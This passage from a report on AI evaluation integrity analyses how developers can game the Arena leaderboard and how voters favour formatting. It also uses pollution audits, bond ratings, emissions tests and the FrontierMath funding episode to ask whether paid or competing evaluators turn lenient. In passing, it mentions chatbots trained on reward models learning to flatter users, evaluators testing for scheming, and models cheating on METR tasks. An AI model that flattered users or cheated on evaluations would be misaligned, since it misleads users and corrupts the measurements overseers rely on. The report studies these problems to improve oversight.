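The policy also sets a minimum for Arena's earlier promise to keep a "sizable portion" of its sampling for public models. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, and the rest must include one, so up to 80% of battles could still involve a private variant.

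Even with fresh votes, a developer could publicly release several near-identical models, each with its own chance of a lucky score, and advertise whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues simulated this with Arena's scores from January 2026 and found that one extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. The gains were larger on specialised leaderboards, such as coding, which have fewer votes per pair.

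They propose that each developer rank its own models before seeing the results. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Submitting a second copy of a model would not improve a developer's chances, because the developer could not know in advance which copy would score higher by luck. Developers might misreport their ranking to protect a model they care about on a particular leaderboard, though the researchers show that this incentive shrinks as votes accumulate.

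### Voters' taste in answers

It matters that developers choose variants by vote because voters respond to presentation as well as usefulness. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind Arena, introduced "style control". It adds the two answers' differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry model, estimates how much each one helps an answer win, and removes that advantage from the scores.

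In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied a broader version of this method to 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government, where Zilinskas works. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning, after adjusting for length, vocabulary and which models had written the answers. That advantage would be worth about 18 points on Arena's scale, slightly more than a developer would gain by luck from testing ten variants. An answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied than its rival's had 17% better odds.

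On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

The adjusted ranking looks more plausible but is not clearly more accurate. A good answer to a complicated question may need headings and length, so adjusting for them can discount real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues checked 38 of the models against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The raw ranking's correlation with the index was 0.72, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between the first two could easily be chance, but neither adjustment brought the ranking closer to the index. Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted versions.

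*RSI Arena* (2026) found a stronger link between length and winning in a much smaller sample, where the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Style control reduced the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 points to 208, but hardly changed how well their ratings matched their progress on benchmarks.

Raters do not always prefer longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), which compares models at role-playing, raters had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, and the winning answer was longer in only 51% of comparisons. This may be partly because the answers were short and had little formatting, but the result suggests that raters pay less attention to length when they have to explain their choices. Arena's unpaid visitors do not have to explain theirs, and Arena would probably lose many votes if it required them to.

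Evidence about flattery is less direct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use to train their chatbots. Both favoured agreeable answers to a similar degree. The study did not measure how many Arena votes flattery wins, but it suggests how flattery could raise a model's score without the developer trying to cheat. Training a chatbot to score well on a reward model may also teach it to agree with users, including those who vote on Arena.

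## Does being paid by the assessed company bias an assessor?

Being paid by the assessed company probably does bias an assessor, at least when the company also chooses the assessor and nobody checks the work. The best evidence comes from pollution audits and bond ratings. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study comparing AI evaluators paid by developers with those paid by someone else, and Kalkar and colleagues say the effect of conflicts of interest on evaluators' judgement still needs research.

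The closest evidence for AI is a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Language models played developers, funders and a regulator, and the simulated evaluator earned fees from the developers it scored. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model and get an early look at how new benchmarks would be scored. In both runs, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened slightly. This suggests that selling extra attempts and early information can inflate scores, although the researchers built these advantages into the rules. The simulation did not test whether a fee changes an evaluator's judgement, because the simulated evaluator could not choose to be lenient.

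### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures water and air pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

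Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
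- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

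Late in the second year, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules and found that auditors had been making numbers up. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, the auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit. They put 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

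The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

Pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to comparison plants about six months after the last audit. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

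The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalised if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

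### Payment was one of four changes

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from ending direct payment, because every plant under the new rules was subject to all the changes at once. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Some of the changes would probably not work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. If auditors were assigned but nobody checked their work, they could collect the flat fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe.

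There is some evidence that checks and rewards had effects of their own. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, interrupting a steady decline. The researchers did not randomise this change, so something else could have caused the jump. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate after recent checks by the engineers at plants under the old rules, which still chose and paid their auditors. If this finding holds, regular checks can make auditors more honest even when the client pays.

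Writers on AI sometimes leave out this complication. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, attributes Gujarat's more accurate reports to payment from a central pool, and concludes that companies should ideally neither select nor directly pay their auditors. This may be good advice, but proposals that copy only the central pool could work much less well than the Gujarat experiment did.

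### S&P's switch to charging issuers

Bond ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. A rating is an estimate of how likely the issuer is to repay the bond. The American agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

For about four years, bond issuers paid Moody's for ratings while investors paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards, they rose to match Moody's. An improving economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

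The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. It lowered the interest that issuers paid by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, but the effect is modest and far less serious than the invented readings in Gujarat.

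Higher ratings are not necessarily worse ratings. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once they charged issuers. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives an agency more private information, which would mean that S&P's earlier ratings were too harsh because it had less information.

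Both explanations could be partly right, since better information might make ratings more accurate overall while fees influence the borderline ones. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) cites two other studies that found investor-paid ratings more accurate than issuer-paid ones, so the evidence leans towards bias but doesn't settle the question.

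Behr and colleagues also show that ratings can get worse even when the payer stays the same. Moody's had been charging issuers since 1970. In June 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to base brokers' capital requirements on ratings from a few approved agencies, including Moody's and S&P, which guaranteed demand for those agencies' ratings whatever their quality. Among bonds with the same Moody's rating, those rated after the 1975 change were more likely to default.

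The 1975 rules also complicate the S&P study, because they fall within the period it covers. The rules applied to both S&P and Moody's, so comparing the two agencies should remove most of the rules' effect, unless the agencies responded differently.

The argument about private information is weaker for AI evaluators than for rating agencies. METR has seen unreleased models, raw reasoning and unredacted risk reports without taking a fee, so developers can share secrets with an evaluator they don't pay.

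### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to test frontier models. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Under their agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Epoch had asked for permission before the announcement, but OpenAI gave it only shortly before presenting its model o3 in December. Epoch then named OpenAI as a funder, but did not say what OpenAI had received in return.

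OpenAI reported a record score for o3 on FrontierMath, a benchmark made by Epoch AI. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to OpenAI's funding of the benchmark, and Epoch soon published the main terms. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

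The episode does not show that Epoch favoured OpenAI or that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, though only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the 50 problems with hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

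The proven fault is that people did not know about OpenAI's interest. When OpenAI advertised o3's score, readers could not take into account that the company owned the test and had most of the answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was the sponsor, although the agreement allowed Epoch to tell them so. If they had known, some might have declined to help or asked for different terms.

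The hidden solutions provide a useful but limited check. If a developer had trained on the other 250 solutions, its model should do better on those problems than on the 50 with hidden solutions. But with only 50 problems, a model that solves about a quarter of them could easily show a gap of more than 10 percentage points by chance, so the comparison would reliably catch only a large advantage. OpenAI also receives the text of the 50 problems, so it could in principle find the solutions itself.

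Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information from the outset. It kept working for OpenAI, which had already commissioned a further set of harder problems. This response is reasonable if the main fault was secrecy. It would not be enough if the funding itself influenced Epoch's choices, such as which kinds of problem to include, but there is no evidence that it did.

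### Where AI differs from pollution and bonds

Duflo and colleagues could prove that auditors filed false reports by comparing the reports with measurements engineers took of the same pollutants a few days later. Behr and colleagues could compare ratings with how many bonds defaulted.

Some AI tests could be checked in a similar way. If the developer allowed it, a second evaluator could run the same capability test on the same checkpoint, and a large unexplained difference between the results would be suspicious.

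Safety scores are harder to check because they depend so much on the method. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that the choice of scoring method affected the results more than the choice of questions. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could therefore choose a lenient but defensible scoring method rather than invent numbers as auditors in Gujarat did. If a second evaluator used a stricter method and got a worse result, that would not prove the first was biased.

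For rare and severe AI risks, there may be no outcome to compare an evaluation with, since an honest evaluator and a lenient one look equally good in a year without a disaster. Rating agencies, by contrast, know that some of the bonds they overrate will default. Being paid by the assessed company could therefore bias AI evaluators more than it biased rating agencies, and the bias might go unnoticed.

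Unlike AI developers, plants in Gujarat also needed an audit by law and, under the new rules, had to accept the assigned auditor. A central pool would not give AI evaluators the same security while developers can refuse them access. The possibility of being refused access put pressure on METR over its Frontier Risk Report, even though it took no fee.

### Reputation, repeated contact and public methods

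Defenders of paid assessors reply that dishonesty would be bad for business. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* presents this argument for rating agencies, which is that they depend too heavily on investors' trust to risk it for any fee. The paper also cites evidence, including the S&P study, that who pays affects ratings on average, so reputation does not remove the problem entirely.

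Reputation had some value even in Gujarat. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that some auditors in the same market did good work and appeared to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise. Plants with better auditors also received fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that these auditors used their reputation to shield selected clients from the regulator's attention. If so, honest work could be profitable, but partly because it protected clients from scrutiny. Reputation did not stop auditors in the market as a whole from filing false reports.

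Concern for reputation probably works best as a check on assessors when many people would notice a mistake. Behr and colleagues found that the likelihood of default at a given credit rating rose more for small companies than for large ones, and a small company's failure does less damage to a rating agency's reputation. By the same logic, an AI evaluator has more reason to be careful in a public report on a famous model than in a private test that only the developer will see.

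Repeated contact with a developer can make an assessor better informed but less impartial. Learning how a company works takes time, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that complex audits may need assignments longer than a year. Contact also allows follow-up questions, like those from METR that led Anthropic to correct its 2025 sabotage report. But assessors can become too sympathetic to people they work with for years. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research arguing that auditors cannot remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own experiment gives some grounds for optimism, since auditors who had worked under the old system became much more honest when the incentives changed.

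Publishing an audit's methods lets outsiders spot leniency without waiting for a disaster. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, and that when the client pays, publishing the terms and following industry standards may improve the audit's quality. Publication only helps if people can read the results. *Outsider Oversight* points out that HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the results of its audit.

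Epoch had good reason to keep the FrontierMath problems secret, since developers could have trained models on them. But it could have told readers who owned the problems and who had the solutions, without revealing the problems or solutions themselves, if it had insisted on permission to do so before it signed the agreement.

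## Does competition between evaluators improve their assessments?

Competition can make assessments stricter or more lenient, depending mainly on what the paying customer wants and whether that customer can hide a bad result. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator may well want a quick, favourable report, so more competition for its business could make evaluations worse. AI evaluators have competed too little for anyone to measure this directly, so the best evidence comes from credit ratings and car emissions tests.

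### The case for competition

When only one organisation tests for a particular danger, outsiders can't easily tell whether its tests are any good. A second evaluator gives them results to compare. If the two evaluators disagree about the same model, either one has made a mistake or they have measured different things.

Several evaluators will also try more methods than a single evaluator would. METR measures the length of tasks an AI agent can finish, Apollo Research looks for scheming, and a newcomer might think of a danger that both have missed. A government that funded only one official evaluator would have to guess in advance which methods were worth paying for.

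Competition should also lower prices, so developers can buy more testing for the same money, and it may push evaluators to reveal more of what they know. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) describes a model by Lizzeri (1999) in which a monopoly rating agency gives every seller the same grade. Buyers learn nothing from the grade, yet every seller pays for it. When a second agency enters, both end up revealing everything. The model shows how an agency without rivals can profit from being vague, although real monopolies are less extreme.

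### Regulatory markets

The most developed proposal for using competition comes from Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards leave decisions about public values to people whom voters can't remove. Their solution is a market of private regulators under public control:

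1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. The law requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but the company can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

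Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would require every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company by a set date. A group of experts would license companies whose testing gives "high confidence" that a model doesn't help non-state actors make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and could replace this general principle with more specific measures as they learned more.

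Under this proposal, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence would set how well they must protect the public. A regulator that won customers by being lenient would lose its licence. Its rivals would have a reason to report it, and the government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract investors and engineers who would not work for a public agency.

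However, the licence can guarantee only the quality that the government can measure. The government can count car accidents but not the biological attacks that a better red team would have prevented, so the experts would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results. Regulators could then cut any aspect of quality that the experts overlooked, to save money or please a customer.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other ways the market could fail. If only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, they may not provide enough business for competing regulators, and frontier AI is close to that point. Private regulators might help their customers cheat. Governments might also neglect their oversight role. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. American aviation regulators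 had far too little money to oversee Boeing before its 737 MAX crashes, despite repeated warnings from government inspectors.

To keep the market competitive, Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make it easier to switch regulators. They also want regulators to operate in several countries, which would give each one more potential customers. But a developer that can switch easily can leave a regulator for being too strict as well as for being too slow.

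Fathom supports licensed verifiers and has spent two years developing such a scheme, but it has doubts about using competition for the most serious risks. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026) leaves open whether there should be a single verifier or a market. Fathom thinks that competition suits voluntary schemes better than mandatory ones, and that participation should be mandatory where the danger is catastrophic. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy proposal also includes safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators.

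### Shopping among honest evaluators

A developer can get a misleadingly good report even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer that hires one evaluator will get a clean report 20% of the time. If it hires three, and their errors are independent, it will get at least one clean report 49% of the time. It can then publish that report and keep the others private.

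If the developer has to publish all three reports, readers will miss the danger only when all three evaluators do, which happens less than 1% of the time. The evaluators do the same work whether or not the developer has to publish every report. The advantage of publishing everything would be smaller in practice, because evaluators with similar training and methods tend to miss the same things, but it would still be large.

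Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) developed this idea into a model of credit ratings. As Doherty and colleagues summarise it, sellers who can compare several ratings before the market sees any of them will choose the best, so published ratings are too high on average. The problem gets worse as assets become more complex. Agencies mostly agree about a simple bond, which leaves the seller little to choose from, but they can honestly disagree about a complicated one. Evaluators could probably disagree about AI safety in the same way, since test results depend heavily on the scoring method.

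In the model of Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), agencies can also inflate ratings deliberately, and are more likely to do so when more investors take ratings at face value. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that competition worsens the problem in both models. Readers who learn from a system card only that "external experts" tested an AI model closely resemble these trusting investors.

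### What an evaluator has to lose

Evaluators have a financial reason to be honest, because customers or donors may leave if someone exposes a false verdict. Competition can weaken this reason. If exposure would cost an evaluator future business worth V, and the chance of exposure is p, the expected cost of a lenient verdict is p × V. An evaluator that cares only about money will stay honest as long as it would gain less than p × V by being lenient.

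The table is an illustration with invented numbers. It compares a single evaluator with four that share the same work at half the price.

| Market | Chance of exposure (p) | Future business of each evaluator (V) | Largest gain it would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 10% | $20 million | $2 million |
| Four evaluators at half the price | 10% | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
| Four evaluators, with much more exposure | 80% | $2.5 million | $2 million |

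Halving the price and dividing the work by four cuts V to an eighth, so a much smaller gain is enough to make leniency profitable. If the evaluator gained only the fee for one evaluation by being lenient, that gain would also halve, partly offsetting the effect. But a favourable verdict is worth as much to the developer as before, and the developer could offer other benefits, such as more work.

Rival evaluators might raise the chance of exposure by checking each other's reports. In this example, they would have to raise it from 10% to 80% to restore the original protection. That seems unlikely for tests of rare and severe risks, where a missed danger may never become apparent.

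The illustration assumes that an exposed evaluator loses its business. A monopoly might keep its business because its customers have nowhere else to go. Becker and Milbourn cite a theory from Hörner (2002) that reputation works better with competition for this reason. The argument is sound when customers want accurate results, but customers who want lenient results may not leave an evaluator for having been lenient.

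### Fitch's growth and the quality of bond ratings

Becker and Milbourn tested these ideas on American corporate bonds, for which Moody's and S&P had long been the dominant rating agencies. A third agency, Fitch, grew quickly from the late 1990s, partly by buying smaller rivals. In the median industry, its share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed across industries.

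Both agencies gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch had gained more market share. When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), company ratings rose by the equivalent of one company in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. Adjusting for fixed differences between companies and for their finances reduced this to about one in nine. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

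The ratings also became less informative. They matched the market's view of bonds less closely and were worse at predicting which companies would default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P placed in the riskier part of its scale were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those in the safer part, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. This large difference comes from one version of the analysis, but the other tests point the same way.

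Shopping can't easily explain these results. Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so an issuer can't avoid a bad rating from them by choosing Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think the more likely cause is that, as in the p × V argument, Moody's and S&P expected less profit from a good reputation once they had to share the market.

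In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding. They used the same measure of competition but controlled for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. If they are right, something else about the industries where Fitch grew explains why ratings there were higher.

International evidence is closer to Becker and Milbourn's view. HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023), a research summary, reports that the global agencies tend to give stricter ratings where they have more market power. S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings elsewhere after a Japanese agency gained official recognition in the United States. However, stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating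 quality* found that agencies' strategies for rating government bonds vary across the economic cycle. Results from one period may therefore not hold in another.

Taken together, these studies give some reason to expect competition to raise ratings when issuers pay, but the effect is modest and disputed.

### Emissions tests in New York

Stronger evidence that competition can encourage leniency comes from car inspections in New York State, which licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the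 same station the following year, and many stations also earn money from repairs.

Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car would pass by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on what the researchers adjusted for. About 7% of cars failed, so even at the lowest estimate, a station with one more nearby rival passed about one in 100 cars that it would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times this effect, and leniency kept increasing up to about the sixth.

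Several comparisons suggest that competition was the cause:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of city governments and universities, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- New stations, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established stations did.
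- Competition raised pass rates for cars from before 2001, whose test was easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect on newer cars.

The result for newer cars is encouraging for AI evaluation. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several internal checks. An older car could pass with two of these checks incomplete, while a newer car could have only one. This stricter limit made cheating harder and apparently removed most of the harm from competition. Some AI tests are similarly hard to manipulate, such as those in which a model has to find a hidden flag on a computer. A written judgement about whether a developer's risk report is convincing leaves much more room for leniency.

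New York's experience is also a warning for regulatory markets. The state licensed every station, carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Even so, stations with more rivals were more lenient. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could compete on price, which might reduce the pressure to compete on leniency, but the New York study can't show by how much.

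### When competitors raised standards

Insurance ratings show that competition can have the opposite effect. These ratings measure an insurer's ability to pay claims. In the United States, one agency, A.M. Best, had dominated the market for decades before S&P entered in the late 1980s. S&P fully rated only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992, but more than 250 by the end of the decade.

Doherty and colleagues used public data to estimate each insurer's risk of insolvency and found that S&P required more financial strength than A.M. Best for a similar rating. The insurers that chose to buy S&P's rating were also stronger than average for their A.M. Best grade.

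Each of A.M. Best's grades covered a wide range of insurers, so the strongest insurers in a grade would pay a stricter agency to distinguish them from the weakest. A lenient newcomer would have had little to offer them. A.M. Best responded by disclosing more information, as the researchers' theory had predicted.

This worked because the insurers' customers cared about the ratings. Brokers often refuse to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A−, and companies buying large policies usually want a highly rated insurer. S&P's ratings also supplemented A.M. Best's. In 2000, A.M. Best still covered 94.7% of insurers and S&P covered 27.5%, so few insurers could have used S&P to escape a poor grade.

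A competitor paid by investors can also make an issuer-paid agency more careful. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compares S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, a small agency that sold its ratings to investors, began to cover them. After Egan-Jones began coverage, S&P's ratings followed the companies' credit risk more closely, and changes in them were more informative. Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random, so part of the improvement may have had another cause. But companies did not pay Egan-Jones, so they could not withdraw a fee if they disliked its ratings, and anyone who compared the two agencies' ratings could see when S&P's were too generous.

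### Who chooses, who pays and what the public sees

The four markets differed in who hired the assessor and whether the assessed party could escape a bad result.

| Market | Who chose the assessor | Who paid | Could the assessed party escape a bad result? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds, with Fitch | Issuers, but Moody's and S&P rated nearly all bonds anyway | Issuers | Rarely | Higher and less informative ratings, though researchers dispute this |
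| Emissions tests | Drivers | Drivers | Yes, by going to another station | More cars passed |
| Insurance ratings | Insurers | Insurers | They could decline S&P's rating, but most kept A.M. Best's | A stricter entrant and more disclosure |
| Corporate bonds, with Egan-Jones | Egan-Jones and its subscribers | Investors | No | More informative ratings from S&P |

An evaluator paid by the party it assesses is not always lenient. The insurers paid S&P and got a stricter rating, which they wanted because it helped them sell insurance. Drivers, by contrast, gain little from a strict emissions test, because most of the harm from their pollution falls on other people.

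If a large bank refused to buy a model without a rigorous security report, the model's developer would have a reason to hire a demanding evaluator. That incentive is weaker for catastrophic risks, because most of the potential victims are not customers.

Publishing every result prevents a developer from hiding bad reports, but it does not stop evaluators from being lenient to win the next contract. The corporate bond market may be an example, since Moody's and S&P published almost all their ratings and still seem to have raised them. Publication probably works best when there is also a competing evaluator that the assessed company can't hire or fire.

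### How much do AI evaluators compete?

Evaluators of frontier models compete less than one might expect from how many there are, because many specialise and at most about a third of the evaluations in system cards come from outside organisations. SecureBio tests for biological threats, Irregular for computer security and Apollo for scheming, so a developer that dislikes SecureBio's methods can't switch to Apollo instead. At present, a developer can avoid an unwelcome verdict more easily by not inviting an evaluator than by finding a more lenient one.

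*Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, asks whether new competitors would be start-ups founded by developers' former staff or existing institutions dividing the market between them. Both kinds have begun to appear on a small scale, such as the start-up Irregular and the consultancy Accenture. Developers' former staff would bring scarce knowledge, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that they might still have a financial interest in their former employers.

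Human-rating platforms have even fewer direct competitors. Yupp, which competed with Arena by letting people compare models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. Design Arena also ranks models and sells evaluations to their developers, and the French government's Compar:IA collects votes similar to Arena's, but neither has comparable influence over how people compare chatbots. The Next Web therefore overstated Arena's position only slightly when it concluded that Arena had no direct competitor left.

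Arena faces strong competition for developers' money. Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Handshake. Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training work rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion by April. A developer unhappy with Arena could spend its budget on paid raters instead, but that would not give it a place in Arena's public ranking.

By the p × V argument, Arena's dominance could help keep it honest, because it has much more future business to lose than a small competitor. Dominance could also make Arena complacent, since developers, journalists and voters would find it hard to leave even after a scandal. Nobody has shown whether Arena's ranking became more or less accurate after Yupp closed.

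### Rigour, speed and access

Most buyers of AI evaluations can't judge rigour well enough for evaluators to compete on it. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* draws on interviews with people who sell AI assurance to ordinary businesses as well as to technology companies. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, said she has to help every client define what a good result would be. A large company that needs an evaluation therefore tends to go to one of a few well-known evaluators.

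These interviewees might benefit from accreditation that kept weaker competitors out, and so might Fathom's own proposal. Their account is still plausible because it fits what economists expect when buyers can't see the quality of a service. Without common standards, buyers also can't compare different firms' results. They can compare prices and delivery dates much more easily, so firms are likely to compete on those.

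Frontier developers employ people who can recognise a badly designed test, and they have good reason to want accurate private results. But they also want evaluators to finish before a release date. An evaluator that offers to report in two weeks may win work from one that asks for two months, even if the longer test would find more.

Access may matter more than price in this competition, and it matters even to an evaluator like METR that takes no fees. If two evaluators want the same access, a developer can give it to the one that accepts tighter control over publication. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that a critic does not always lose access. But a developer with more evaluators to choose from would lose less by turning one away.

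The bond market suggests how to limit this problem. Becker and Milbourn explain that agencies can rate ordinary corporate bonds without the issuer's help because companies publish extensive financial data. The issuer of a complex financial product can avoid a rating by withholding information. Benchmark publishers can likewise test released AI models without the developer's permission, but unreleased models are like the complex products. Competition is therefore safer for tests of released models, because a developer can't stop a stricter evaluator from publishing.

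Government institutes could play a similar role to Egan-Jones because developers don't pay them, but they would need to publish enough for readers to notice when a paid evaluator had been too generous. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a market for developing evaluations, supported by accreditation, public tools and brokers who connect outside evaluators with AI companies. A broker could make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator if it chose the evaluator itself, but not if it only gave them a longer list.

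### When several evaluators test the same model

Developers often have several outside evaluators test a model, but usually for different risks. A biology test from SecureBio and a scheming test from Apollo make an assessment broader, but neither result can confirm or contradict the other. Published comparisons of several evaluators' verdicts on the same risk in the same frontier model are hard to find.

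Such comparisons would also be hard to interpret. METR's two estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed by a factor of about 25, depending only on how METR counted cheating. Two evaluators using METR's tasks could therefore publish very different results without either making a calculation error. Unless both explained how they treated cheating, readers might attribute the difference to bias or incompetence.

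The choice of model version can cause a similar problem, as the Llama 4 episode shows. An evaluator that tested only the version Meta released would have seemed to contradict Arena's high ranking, although the two had tested different models under the same name. To check each other's results usefully, evaluators need the same version of the model and similar software tools, and should agree on the scoring rules in advance. They can then deliberately use different methods and learn from any differences in their results.

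### Hidden questions in a simulated market

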